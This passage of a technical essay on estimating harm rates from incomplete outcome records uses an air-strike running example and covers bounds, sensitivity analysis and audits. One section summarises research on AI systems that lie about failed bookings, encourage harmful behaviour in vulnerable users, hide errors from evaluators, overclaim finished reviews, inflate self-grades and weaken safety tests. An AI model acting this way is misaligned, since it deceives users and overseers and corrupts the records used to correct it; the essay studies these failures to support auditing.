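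A discount on these reports is defensible as a stopgap for estimating totals, but it should never be used to label an individual case. The assessor should estimate the discount from a set of claims that someone other than the reporters chose for checking after the claims were filed, and estimate it again whenever the rules or rewards change. Storing the original claim, the supporting evidence and the credited result in separate fields lets a developer replace a bad discount later, which storing only the credited result would not allow.

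Assuming the worst about missing reports can work for a company or an armed force that controls its own cameras and can log whether they were running. It is much less useful to an outsider who can't see classified files. None of these methods will help much if the assessors' careers depend on the answer, so the people who check outcomes should report to someone other than the commander or manager whose system caused those outcomes.

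## Checking whether the AI system can influence its own labels

Unlike a pilot who inflates a claim, an AI system can distort its own outcome record without any motive, because training strengthens whatever behaviour preceded a good label. If customers who are told "all done" rarely complain, a system that learns from complaints will tell more customers "all done", including some whose problem it hasn't fixed. This differs from performative prediction, where the model changes the outcome itself, because here the reported outcome can change while the actual outcome stays the same.

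An AI system can influence its own labels in three ways. It may influence the people who report outcomes, by reassuring them or controlling what they see. It may write the report itself. Or it may store its own judgement of whether an action succeeded and learn from that judgement later. In each case the detection rate depends partly on the policy, so a rate measured before retraining may be wrong afterwards.

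### The corrupted reward channel

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, describe a system that learns from rewards between 0 and 1. In state s the true reward is Ṙ(s), but the system observes

R̂(s) = Cₛ(Ṙ(s))

where the corruption function Cₛ can differ from state to state. One of their examples is a program that learned to play a boat-racing game by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, which earned points but lost every race.

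If any corruption is possible, no learning method can guarantee good results. The proof pairs each possible world with a mirror image, in which every true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function undoes this change in the observed rewards. The system observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it acts the same way in both. Its average true rewards in the two worlds therefore add up to 1, so an average of 0.9 in one means 0.1 in the other. It follows that every policy's worst-case loss is at least half the largest loss possible. The 2% recorded at buildings in the running example is ambiguous in the same way.

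Limiting the number of corrupt states does not prevent large losses. Everitt and colleagues construct cases with at most two corrupt states and plenty of good ones, in which a system facing ten risky states can still lose 0.9 of a possible 1 per step in the long run. Even a system that allows for corruption and reasons by Bayes' rule can lose this much, because it cannot find out which states are corrupt.

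The system learns about each state only while it is in that state, so it has no evidence against a high reward observed in a corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues prove that the system can learn the true rewards if it can also observe each state's reward from other states, either from one known to be safe or from more than 2q others, where q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If q is 2, observations from five other states are enough, because at least three of them give the true value and form a majority.

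For a strike on a building, the vantage points might include a hospital, a landlord and a neighbour. The vote works only if the limit q is correct. If the system sends every vantage point the same misleading summary, it may corrupt them all. The paper recommends assuming such a limit for faulty sensors and suggests analysing mistaken human evaluations differently.

### Acting on the people who report

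Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model with prior safety training, on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the model mentioned the error. Over several rounds of training, the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, continue without mentioning the error, or talk the user out of travelling, so failed bookings disappeared from the feedback even though the tool still failed.

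In another setting, some simulated users rewarded the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Their feedback could not reveal the harm, because the people at risk were the ones who approved.

Adding safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved scores on standard safety tests but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking task it replaced lying with subtler attempts to talk the user out of booking. Williams and colleagues used no real users, so their experiments show what training on this kind of feedback can produce, but not how common such feedback is.

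*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) explains how this can happen even when evaluators are honest and careful. It analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a system's outputs and developers train the system to produce the kind those people prefer. In one example, an assistant installs software and can hide error messages from the log that the evaluator reads.

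Suppose the installation works 60% of the time. A success is worth 10, a visible failure −10, and a hidden failure −12 because it takes longer to find. Ordinary logging is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and hiding errors is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. An evaluator who finds nothing in the log doesn't know whether the assistant hid a failure or never tried, which would be worth 0. If they give hidden failure a probability of p, hiding errors appears to be worth

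0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12p = 6 − 4.8p

This is more than 2 unless p is above 83%, so even an evaluator who thinks silence has a 50% chance of meaning failure will reward the assistant for hiding errors.

Lang and colleagues prove a general version for cases where events fully determine what evaluators see. Compared with the truly best policy, a policy that only looks best must make evaluators overestimate it more, give up real value to stop them underestimating it, or both. An example of the second is filling the log with details that the user doesn't want.

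They propose training with a correct model of what the evaluator sees and believes. In four small simulations where standard training chose the wrong policy, this method found the best policy in three, though they attribute one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, a successful installation produced the same log whether or not the assistant was hiding errors, so feedback could not determine how the evaluator valued success with hiding and success without it. A developer would also need to know what real evaluators believe when they see an empty log, which is hard to establish.

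### Asking again after the outcome is known

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tried giving evaluators the outcome before asking for a rating. They trained one shopping assistant on ratings given at the end of a conversation and another on ratings given after a simulated outcome, such as whether the television had the required 8K screen. A language model supplied the ratings used in training. The researchers then tested both assistants with 200 people, who rated the service, learned whether any item they had bought met their requirements, and rated it again:

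| Assistant trained on | Immediate rating (1 to 5) | Later rating (1 to 5) | Value of the decision (−1 to 1) | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings were practically the same, so they didn't reveal the unsuitable purchases. The later ratings did, and training on simulated outcomes greatly reduced such purchases. But people who bought nothing received no new information, so even the later ratings could miss a case where the assistant had wrongly discouraged someone from making a good purchase.

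Liang and colleagues argue that the simulator doesn't have to be accurate, because the assistant can't influence the simulated outcome by what it tells the customer. That may be enough to remove the assistant's incentive to flatter, but it isn't enough for training a harm model. A simulated outcome is only another prediction, and it can't reveal a kind of harm that the simulator doesn't represent. The harm model's developer should therefore wait for real outcomes.

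### Writing the report

Many AI agents finish a task by reporting what they did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and compared their reports with logs of what they had read. A file counted as opened if the agent saw a single distinctive line from it. Agents still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the report either falsely claimed a full review or did not disclose the gap.

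The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that opened every file missed 32% of them, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58%. Agents that told their readers the review was incomplete missed even more, 77%. A database built from the false reports would list the missed defects as "checked, none found".

Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to other agents raised coverage, but 83–100% of the reviews that remained incomplete, depending on the model, still didn't disclose that they were incomplete. OpenAI had rewarded a model for admitting failure on impossible tasks, but its GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete runs. Smyth and colleagues designed the reviews to be demanding and warn against applying these rates to all agent tasks.

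Customer-service agents show how such reports can distort a comparison of risks. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, compared agents' closing messages with the state of the database after simulated tasks. The last row below shows the failure rate a developer would record by believing every clear claim of success:

| | Airline | Telecom |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,797 | 4,050 |
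| Actual failures | 393 (22%) | 442 (11%) |
| Share of failures reported as successes | 45% | 3% |
| Recorded failure rate | 12% | 11% |

Airline tasks failed twice as often, but the record would show almost no difference. In the telecom tasks, a simulated customer could check the result independently, which may explain why false claims were so rare. Only one setting allowed such a check, so other differences could also be responsible.

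Using another AI model to check the claims did not work well. Across five judge models and several kinds of instructions, the best AUROC for telling false successes from real ones was 0.65, partly because confident language skewed their judgments. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. But Advani trained it on verified outcomes, which a developer would need to obtain first. If the developer then trained the agent to satisfy the classifier, the agent might only learn different wording.

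An agent's signal that it has finished is an even weaker label. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports that four of six text-based agents signalled completion in 99–100% of runs where the researchers had altered the website's behaviour. Between 54% and 85% of those runs had failed.

Missing reports also need a separate code. In robot tasks described in *CodeActionBench* (2026), one system based on Claude Opus admitted 29.3% of its failures and claimed success in 26.8%. It made no claim about the remaining 44% or so, which can happen when an attempt reaches its time or computing limit. A database that recorded success whenever the system didn't admit failure would count 71% of this system's failures as successes.

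### Learning from its own verdict

Some agents keep notes on past tasks and consult them later, so their behaviour can change without retraining. Shao, Ren and colleagues (*Your Agent May Misevolve*, 2025) gave seven models invented histories of past actions and the feedback on them, then a new request. In more than 60% of the 40 cases, leading models of that year repeated what had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the business, and none did so without the histories.

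In one medical case, the agent recommended reassurance and breathing exercises to someone who had been shot, because these had worked well before. In another scenario, a customer-service agent offered refunds that nobody had requested, and customers' ratings reflected their satisfaction but not the company's loss. In a simulation of 100 interactions, an agent behaved steadily until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety collapsed by round 60.

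Shao and colleagues told agents to treat memories as references and decide independently. This reduced the average rate of harmful choices from 71.8% to 51.4%, which is useful but far from a solution.

When an agent grades its own work, its mistakes can accumulate. In *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents*, Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues (2026) found that three models marked 31% to 54% of their own wrong answers to factual questions as correct. They then tested an agent on 1,534 database questions. For each question, the agent looked up four similar past cases and its own grades for them. It graded 76% of its wrong answers and 90% of its right ones as correct.

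Let p be the share of trusted memories that are wrong, and e the agent's error rate. The researchers estimated that

e = 0.32 + 0.38p

so the agent makes more mistakes when it consults more bad examples. The resulting share of wrong answers among newly trusted memories is

p = 0.76e / [0.76e + 0.90(1 − e)]

If bad memories had no effect on later answers, the error rate e would stay at 32% and p would be 28%. Instead, a p of 28% raises e to 43%, which raises p to 39%, and so on until p settles at 45%. The researchers observed a p of 42%.

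They then marked down memories that showed signs of error, such as a query that crashed or returned nothing when the question called for an answer. This did not require knowing the correct answers. Accuracy, averaged over two runs, was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory and 56.9% after the suspect memories were marked down. Queries that ran normally but gave a wrong answer are harder to catch this way.

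Using a stronger AI grader helped only a little. On the factual questions, one model's stored grades had a correlation of 0.22 with the truth. The correlation rose to 0.32 after regrading by a more capable model, GPT-5.4, and to 0.81 after a check against retrieved documents. When three AI judges all agreed, they were right only 21% of the time.

The reason is that graders can share the same mistakes. Suppose that a stored grade is wrong by b and the second grader's error is βb, ignoring unrelated noise. Moving the grade halfway towards the second grader's leaves an error of

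(1 + β)b / 2

This halves the error if β is 0, but removes only a tenth of it if β is 0.8. The developer of a harm model should therefore prefer evidence from a different source, such as a hospital record, over a second opinion from a better model that reads the same report.

An agent's memories can also weaken the checks and tests that detect harm. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) tested six frontier models and found that memories of requests to skip confirmation on minor coding chores led agents to skip checks on simulated high-stakes tasks. Notes from legitimate repairs of outdated software tests also led agents to weaken correct tests that caught broken safeguards. If a weakened test misses a broken safeguard, later failures of that safeguard may never be recorded.

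### Checks for an auditor

An auditor can start by asking whether a different message from the system could have changed the label for the same outcome. The auditor can test this by giving two groups of reviewers the same evidence and showing only one group the system's account. If that group finds fewer harms, the account is influencing the labels.

The auditor can run a similar test on people affected by the system. In the running example, suppose the system normally contacts residents after acting at a building. The auditor randomly picks 600 of the 1,200 sites and has a neutral clerk contact the residents there instead. Residents report harm at 12 of the system's sites and 24 of the clerk's. The difference is two percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 0.1 to 3.9, so contact with the system probably suppresses reports. The test does not give the true harm rate, because residents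 may also withhold reports from the clerk. Without random assignment, one group of sites might be more dangerous than the other.

Averages can hide an effect on a small group. If the system misleads 2% of users, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none of them. Comparing results for different kinds of users works better, as does reading extra conversations with those who seem unusually dependent on the system or pleased with it.

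The auditor also needs some labels that the system can't affect. Someone else should choose these cases at random after the action and check them without reading the system's account. Developers should keep the results out of training and the system's memory, or the system could learn to satisfy these checks too. If the ordinary labels improve over several updates but the protected ones do not, the system's reporting has probably changed without any improvement in the actual outcomes.

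When an agent writes its own reports, the auditor can compare a sample of its claims with the action log. The agent must not be able to alter this log. A match shows that the agent did the work, but not that the work had the intended result.

Early and late reports should come from the same people, because those who answer a second survey may be unusually satisfied or unusually angry. The delay between reports has to be long enough for problems to appear. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies user reports of failures and found that 10.3% involved agents misreporting their actions. One user discovered only later that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged despite reporting otherwise.

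Some decline between early and late ratings is normal, since any product can develop faults. The auditor should compare the decline with the one seen for an earlier version of the system or for a service run by people. In the shopping study, both groups of customers started out equally satisfied, but ratings later fell by 1.09 points for the assistant trained on immediate feedback and did not fall for the other assistant.

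To test an agent with a memory, the auditor can use the design from *Lessons from Luck* (2026). *Lessons from Luck* randomly assigned a good or bad outcome to a decision of known quality and had a model write a lesson from it. Later sessions of the same model then received identical evidence, with only the stored lesson varied. If the agent's next decision depends on which outcome was assigned, the agent is learning from chance through its memory.

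## Setting bounds when no correction identifies the harm rate

A developer may have no detection rate they can justify, no later signal of harm and no independent inspectors. Any single corrected harm rate would then depend on a guess. The developer can still work out which harm rates are compatible with the record, and that range is sometimes narrow enough to settle a decision.

### Worst-case bounds

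The simplest range needs no assumption about the missing outcomes. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, derives it from the fact that an overall rate is a weighted average of the rates in its parts. Let Y = 1 if an action did harm, and Z = 1 if its outcome is known. Then

P(Y = 1) = P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(Y = 1 | Z = 0) P(Z = 0)

The data supply every term except P(Y = 1 | Z = 0), the harm rate among actions with unknown outcomes. That rate could be anything from 0 to 1, so

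P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1) ≤ P(Y = 1 | Z = 1) P(Z = 1) + P(Z = 0)

Economists call these Manski bounds. The distance between them is P(Z = 0), the share of unknown outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, stress that collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because each new batch also has missing outcomes.

In the running example, the record for the 1,200 buildings where the system acted contains 24 harms. Any of the other 1,176 entries could be a missed harm, so the harm rate lies between 2% and 100%. If inspectors had instead checked 120 buildings, found 24 harms and left the other 1,080 entries blank, the 96 buildings they cleared would lower the upper bound to 92%.

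The record contains no information about harm in the 2,800 buildings where the system never acted, so the bounds on their harm rate are 0% and 100%. But an analyst who knows from outside the record that the system chose buildings at random can apply any range for the 1,200 buildings where it acted to the other 2,800. The analyst could not do this if staff had chosen the buildings.

Stronger assumptions narrow the range:

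| Assumption about the 1,200 building actions | Possible harm rate |
|---|---|
| No false alarms | 2% to 100% |
| Detection rate between 5% and 30% | 7% to 40% |
| Detection rate between 8% and 12% | 17% to 25% |
| Detection rate exactly 10% | 20% |

Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility" holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger. A developer should therefore stop at the last row whose assumptions they could defend to a sceptic. The figures do not account for chance. Allowing for it in the count of 24 recorded harms would widen the second range to about 4–60%.

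Another middle course is to limit how far the unknown cases can differ from the known ones. Dominitz and Manski give the example of people who don't answer election polls. The harm rate was 20% at the 120 inspected buildings, and the developer might assume that the rate at the other 1,080 is within ten percentage points of that. The overall rate would then be between 11% and 29%.

Differences between decision-makers can also narrow the range. In the example where the exact formula of Chen and colleagues failed, the strict official's record alone allows a harm rate of 2% to 87%, because the outcomes at 85% of sites are unknown. The record of the official who favoured empty buildings allows 4% to 54%. Both officials received the same mix of sites, so the harm rate must lie in both ranges, which leaves 4% to 54%.

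When several ranges are combined, the narrowest may not affect the result. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records give ranges of 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100% for patients' chance of survival. The ranges overlap at 50–60%, and would do so even without the narrowest, 40–70%. If they did not overlap at all, the clinicians could not have had similar patients.

### How wrong an assumption would have to be

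An analyst can also accept that unmeasured factors exist and work out how strong they would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Zhang and Small (2026) describe this approach, called sensitivity analysis, in *A simple sensitivity analysis for observational studies*. Their version needs only a published estimate and its confidence interval, so an auditor without access to the data can use it.

When some harms are missed, the recorded harm rate is r, and the system acts if it estimates a harm rate below a threshold t, acting is wrong if the detection rate is below r/t. With a 10% threshold, this break-even detection rate is 40% on open ground and 20% at buildings. An operator who is sure that sensors detect at least 60% of harms on open ground can keep acting there without knowing the exact figure. At buildings, the detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 5% to 30%, which includes the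 break-even rate, so the record can't justify acting.

Hidden reasons for acting need a different measure. *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* uses a model that the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006. Let e be the probability of acting given the recorded circumstances, and e* the probability given the hidden factor as well. The model assumes that

1/Λ ≤ [e*/(1 − e*)] ÷ [e/(1 − e)] ≤ Λ

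so the hidden factor can multiply or divide the odds of acting by at most Λ. If Λ is 1, the hidden factor has no influence.

Suppose that staff, not a lottery, chose the 5,400 open-ground sites, and that the record contains all 270 harms. Staff acted at 90% of the 6,000 sites, so their odds of acting were 0.9/0.1 = 9. If the harm rate across all 6,000 sites were 10%, acting would do harm at 600 of them. Staff acted at only 270 of those 600, a probability of 45% and odds of 0.82. A 10% harm rate would therefore require staff to have avoided dangerous sites so well that their odds of acting there were one-eleventh of their overall odds.

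To judge whether 11 is plausible, *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) suggests leaving out each recorded feature in turn and seeing how much the odds change. Without the type of site, the odds of acting would be 0.66/0.34 = 1.9 everywhere. The odds on open ground are 4.6 times as high. To reach 11, the hidden factor would have to shift the odds more than twice as much as the type of site does. That seems unlikely, but staff may have relied on something far more informative than the recorded features.

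The result was less reassuring in *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (2026), where a hidden factor as influential as total device usage, the strongest recorded factor, could have reduced the estimated effect to zero. The paper adds that the bias would be much smaller if the hidden factor's influences on treatment and outcome were only weakly aligned. *Robust Sensitivity Analysis via Augmented Percentile Bootstrap under Simultaneous Violations of Unconfoundedness* (2025) explains that working backwards in this way, from a chosen effect to the minimum strength a hidden factor would need to produce it, is equivalent to fixing the strength and computing bounds on the effect.

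### Assuming that similar cases have similar harm rates

For actions the system has never taken, a developer can borrow information from similar cases. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, split the value of a new policy into two parts. They estimate the part with overlap by weighting, and bound the rest by assuming that average outcomes change gradually:

|m(x) − m(x′)| ≤ L × d(x, x′)

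Here m(x) is the harm rate in circumstances x, d measures how different two cases are, and L is the fastest rate of change allowed. If the analyst sets no limit on L, only the Manski bounds remain.

Suppose a system has acted at sites with 10 and 20 nearby residents, where the true harm rates are 4% and 6%, but never at sites with more. If each additional resident can change the harm rate by at most 0.3 percentage points, the rate is between 3% and 9% at 30 residents and between 0% and 15% at 50. A 10% threshold would allow the system to act at 30 residents, but not if that limit is 0.4 points or more per resident.

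L is at least 0.2, because the recorded harm rate rose by 2 points over 10 residents, but it could be larger among sites nobody has tried. The way differences between sites are measured also matters, since a school and a warehouse could have the same number of nearby residents. In two partly simulated tests, Khan and colleagues obtained valid bounds that were tighter than those without the smoothness assumption. A developer still has to justify L from knowledge of the sites.

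### Retraining against the worst case

Valdrighi and colleagues use limits of this kind to protect a lender from the errors of retraining only on accepted applicants. For accepted cases, their method uses the actual outcomes. For a rejected case, it needs a lower limit l and an upper limit u on α, the chance that Y = 1. Let ℓ₀ be the model's loss if Y = 0, and Δ the additional loss if Y = 1. The expected loss is ℓ₀ + αΔ, which is a straight line in α, so it is highest at one of the two limits. The method replaces that maximum with a smooth function that is always slightly above it:

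ℓ₀ + log(e^(lΔ) + e^(uΔ))

Besides correct limits, the method needs a loss with a minimum curvature of γ, and it needs the earlier convergence condition, η = εβ/γ < 1, to hold. The retrained model then ends up no further from the stable model that complete outcomes would have produced than

κ / (1 − η)

where κ is the largest gap that a single round can open between robust retraining and retraining on complete data. For logistic regression, κ is at most R/γ times the average width of the limits, counting accepted cases as zero, where R is the largest size of a case's feature vector. Suppose R/γ = 2, η = 0.5, and the lender always rejects 40% of applicants. With limits 0.1 apart, κ is at most 2 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08 and the final distance at most 0.16. With limits of 0 and 1, the final distance could be 1.6.

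In the simulated lending experiment, Valdrighi and colleagues set the limits with a smoothness assumption and tightened them as the lender accepted new kinds of applicant. After 400 rounds, the average limits on a rejected applicant's chance of repaying were 16% and 24%. The distance from the full-information model depended on the value of L:

| Value of L used | Final distance |
|---|---|
| 50% too low | 0.159 |
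| Correct (0.15) | 0.212 |
| 50% too high | 0.282 |
| Estimated from 2,000 random acceptances (0.287) | 0.363 |

The model's loss hardly differed between these versions. The lowest L gave the closest model, but limits that are too tight may exclude the truth, and then the guarantee no longer applies. A doubly robust method diverged in the same experiment, probably because a strict threshold gives some applicants no chance of acceptance.

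The theorem doesn't guarantee that retraining will reach a stable model, that a stable model will be a good one, or that a limited sample will give the same result. It also assumes that the outcomes of accepted cases are true. In the running example, the method would learn the false 2% harm rate at buildings and use it to set limits for similar sites. To avoid this, a developer would have to treat every building outcome as unknown and supply the 7% and 40% limits.

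"Worst case" here refers to prediction error, so the model can predict a harm rate below the upper limit. At sites with 50 residents, the limits are 0% and 15%. A model free to make a separate prediction for these sites would minimize its worst-case loss by predicting about 8.8%. A 10% threshold would then let the system act, even though the harm rate could be 15%.

### Feedback that rules out learning

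In some settings, no method can learn which action is better. In partial monitoring, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees some feedback, but not necessarily the loss. The learner knows in advance what loss and feedback each pair of action and outcome produces. An opponent fixes the sequence of outcomes. Regret is the learner's total loss minus the total loss of the best single action in hindsight.

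*Toward a Classification of Finite Partial-Monitoring Games* (2011) sorted most games with two outcomes into four classes, and *Cleaning up the neighborhood* (Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2018) completed the classification for all finite games. The informal descriptions below follow *On the Minimax Regret in Online Ranking with Top-k Feedback* (2023). The last column omits constants.

| Class | What the learner faces | Growth of regret over n rounds | Regret at n = 1,000,000 |
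|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial | No learning needed | 0 | 0 |
| Easy | Useful information costs little | √n | 1,000 |
| Hard | Useful information is expensive | n^(2/3) | 10,000 |
| Hopeless | No action provides the information needed | n | 1,000,000 |

In the easy and hard classes, average regret per round shrinks towards zero. In the hopeless class it doesn't.

Lattimore and Szepesvári's hopeless example has two actions, two outcomes and the same feedback every time. To apply it to a harm model, suppose each building is either dangerous or safe, and the system loses 1 point for acting at a dangerous building or refusing a safe one. If harm is never recorded, the feedback is always "no harm". The system then behaves the same way whether all the buildings are dangerous or all are safe, as in Everitt and colleagues' mirror-image worlds. Over 10,000 rounds, it must average at least 5,000 mistakes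 in one of these two cases, where a fixed rule would have made none.

Detecting one harm in ten isn't enough to identify the harm rate if the detection rate is unknown and can vary, because a missed harm and a harmless action produce the same feedback even though their losses differ.

Letting the learner accept a loss in exchange for information can change the class of the game. In a spam-filtering example, Lattimore and Szepesvári add a "don't know" action that incurs a loss of c and reveals the answer. The game becomes easy if c is above 0 but no more than half the loss from a mistake, and hard if c is higher. Auditing outcomes could serve the same purpose for a harm model.

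### Choosing an action from a range

Suppose the operator considers the benefit of an action worth a tenth of a harm. The operator should then act where the harm rate is below t = 10%. If the possible harm rates range from l to u, with t between them, the operator needs another rule to decide whether to act.

The upper-bound rule acts only if u is below t. Decision theorists call it maximin, because it chooses the option with the best worst-case outcome. The midpoint rule acts if (l + u)/2 is below t. If the operator must treat all the sites alike, this is the same as minimax regret, which chooses the option with the smallest worst-case shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Acting everywhere could be worse than refusing by up to u − t, and refusing could be worse than acting by up to t − l, so minimax regret acts if u − t is smaller than t − l.

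The two rules part when the operator can act at some sites and refuse others. Manski shows that minimax regret then divides the cases. Here the share of sites where the system acts is

(t − l) / (u − l)

This balances the two possible mistakes. The rules give these answers for open ground with a detection rate between 60% and 90%, for the sites with 50 residents, and for buildings:

| Kind of site | Possible harm rate | Upper bound | Midpoint | Minimax regret, with splitting |
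|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open ground | 4.4% to 6.7% | Act | Act | Act everywhere |
| 50 residents | 0% to 15% | Refuse | Act | Act at two thirds |
| Buildings | 7% to 40% | Refuse | Refuse | Act at a tenth |

The midpoint of the range is not an estimate of the harm rate. For the sites with 50 residents, the midpoint is 7.5%, but extending the straight line from 4% at 10 residents and 6% at 20 would give 12%. A developer who has reason to think some values are more likely than others should weight them by their probabilities to calculate an expected harm rate. *Inequality Sensitive Optimal Treatment Assignment* (2024) confirms that this Bayesian approach, maximin and minimax regret generally give different answers when the data identify only a range.

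Minimax regret is harder to defend at the buildings. Acting at a tenth of the 4,000 would cause about 80 harms at the true rate of 20%, but would reduce the largest possible regret only from 3.3 to 3 percentage points. The rule also counts a lost benefit and an injury on the same scale, though they usually fall on different people. Where harm is irreversible and refusing forgoes little benefit, the upper bound is the better rule.

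### The objection that nothing would be allowed

If we assume only that there are no false alarms, the upper-bound rule would stop the system from acting anywhere. Even on open ground, every "no harm" entry could be a missed harm, so the upper bound is 100%. Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped propose worst-case calculations for surveys in 1954 and later judged the results too large to be useful. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) similarly criticizes worst-case bounds on an effect because they often include zero.

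The rule can also fail to give guidance when refusing might be as disastrous as acting, as when staff decide whether to investigate a report of child abuse. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) notes that when every option can be arbitrarily bad, all decision rules are typically maximin. *Instrumental Variables* (2014) warns that reporting only bounds can hide relevant evidence, because two datasets may give the same bounds even though only one shows a clear effect in some group.

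Much of this objection is to making no assumptions, and a developer can usually defend some assumptions. If the developer assumes a detection rate between 60% and 90%, open ground passes even the upper-bound rule. The buildings still fail the rule, which is the correct result in this example.

A developer can also measure the worst case against the existing policy instead of against zero harm. In *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021) change a policy only where doing so would improve results under every model they consider possible. In a simulated example with smoothness limits, their rule improved results by 2.5%, compared with 4.2% for the best possible rule. They also applied the method to 1,891 cases from Dane County, Wisconsin, where a score warns judges about the risk of violent crime. When the assumed harm from a violent crime was low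 enough, the method classified more people as low risk. When it was high, the method kept the existing rule. The method also left the overall bail recommendations unchanged because the data were too noisy.

A less strict approach allows some risk of doing worse than the existing rules. Jia, Ben-Michael and Imai (2023), in *Bayesian Safe Policy Learning with Chance Constrained Optimization*, studied the Hamlet Evaluation System, whose security scores helped American commanders choose air strike targets in Vietnam. The scores followed fixed rules, so there was no overlap. The researchers searched for rules with better expected results while limiting the risk, averaged across groups of regions, of doing worse than the original. Their revised system rated most regions as more secure. Unlike the strict worst-case method, this approach could recommend substantial changes, but it relied on prior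 assumptions to predict outcomes under scores that regions had never received.

Both methods need reliable outcomes for the existing policy. After the uncorrected update in the running example, the existing policy causes 930 harms, but the record contains 184. A method guaranteed to do no worse than this policy could leave it in place. When the record misses harms, the fallback should be an option whose harm the developer knows independently of the record, such as not acting at sites where refusal is harmless.

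## Buying better outcome data with audits and restrained experiments

Worst-case bounds put the harm rate at buildings between 2% and 100%. Visiting some of the sites can narrow that range, which no further analysis of the same record can do.

### Auditing a random sample

In the running example, the record holds 1,176 "no harm" entries for actions at buildings, of which 216 are missed harms. The operator doesn't know this, but could draw m of the entries at random and send inspectors to those sites. If they find k harms, the estimated harm rate is

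ĥ = [R + M × (k/m)] / A

where R is the number of recorded harms, M the number of "no harm" entries and A the number of actions. The 95% margin of error is about

± 1.96 × (M/A) × √[(k/m)(1 − k/m)/m × (1 − m/M)]

In 100 audits, inspectors would typically find about 18 missed harms. The estimate would then be (24 + 1,176 × 0.18)/1,200 = 19.6%, give or take 7 points. Precision improves slowly after that:

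| Random audits at buildings | Typical range for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% to 100% |
| 25 | 5% to 35% |
| 100 | 13% to 27% |
| 400 | 17% to 23% |

With a 10% threshold, 100 audits are enough to show that the system should not act at buildings, but 25 are too few. The same 100 audits put the detection rate between about 8% and 16%, and the operator can use this range to correct other records from the same period. The audits also provide about 82 confirmed harmless actions, which the bridge function needs.

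The operator should sample each kind of site separately, because a single sample from all the "no harm" entries would put only 18 of every 100 audits at buildings. Open ground needs fewer audits to reach a decision, because only about 1% of its "no harm" entries are false. If inspectors checked 100 of those entries and found no harm, up to about 3% could still be missed harms. Even so, the harm rate on open ground would be at most 7%, which is below the threshold.

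Inspectors have to use a better method than the one that produced the record. If they only rewatched the strike video, they might find no harms in 100 audits, and the formula would put the harm rate at buildings between 2% and 5%. If the model predicts the amount of harm, they should also visit some of the sites with recorded harms, because a record can correctly show that people were hurt but give the wrong number.

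Random audits also discourage false reports, provided that operators must file before they learn which sites inspectors will visit. If inspectors audit 100 of 1,176 entries, a false "no harm" report has an 8.5% chance of being selected. The penalty would therefore have to be about 12 times the operator's gain from falsifying to outweigh that gain on average.

### Why complaints are not a sample

Many organisations investigate only when somebody complains. Suppose residents complain about 60 of the building sites entered as "no harm", and inspectors confirm harm at 48 of them. Adding these 48 to the record gives a harm rate of (24 + 48)/1,200 = 6%, so buildings would wrongly pass the threshold. Applying the 80% confirmation rate to every "no harm" entry instead gives a harm rate of 80%. The true rate is 20%, but the operator could not work that out from the complaints.

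Investigating complaints is still worthwhile if the operator also audits some sites that drew no complaints. The other 1,116 entries contain 168 missed harms, so auditing a random 100 of them would typically find 15. The estimate is then (24 + 48 + 1,116 × 0.15)/1,200 = 20%, with a slightly smaller margin of error than before.

Outside investigators often face the same limitation. Mwatana's *Deaths and Human Costs* documents civilian casualties from 46 American air strike incidents in Yemen. It is valuable evidence about those incidents, but nobody can calculate a harm rate from it because it includes only strikes that harmed civilians.

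### A survey of every strike in three places

In *The Uncounted*, the journalists Khan and Gopal (2017) came much closer to an audit. They chose three areas of northern Iraq that Islamic State had held: the centres of the towns of Shura and Qaiyara, and Aden, a crowded district of east Mosul. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes they could identify there, whether or not anyone had reported casualties.

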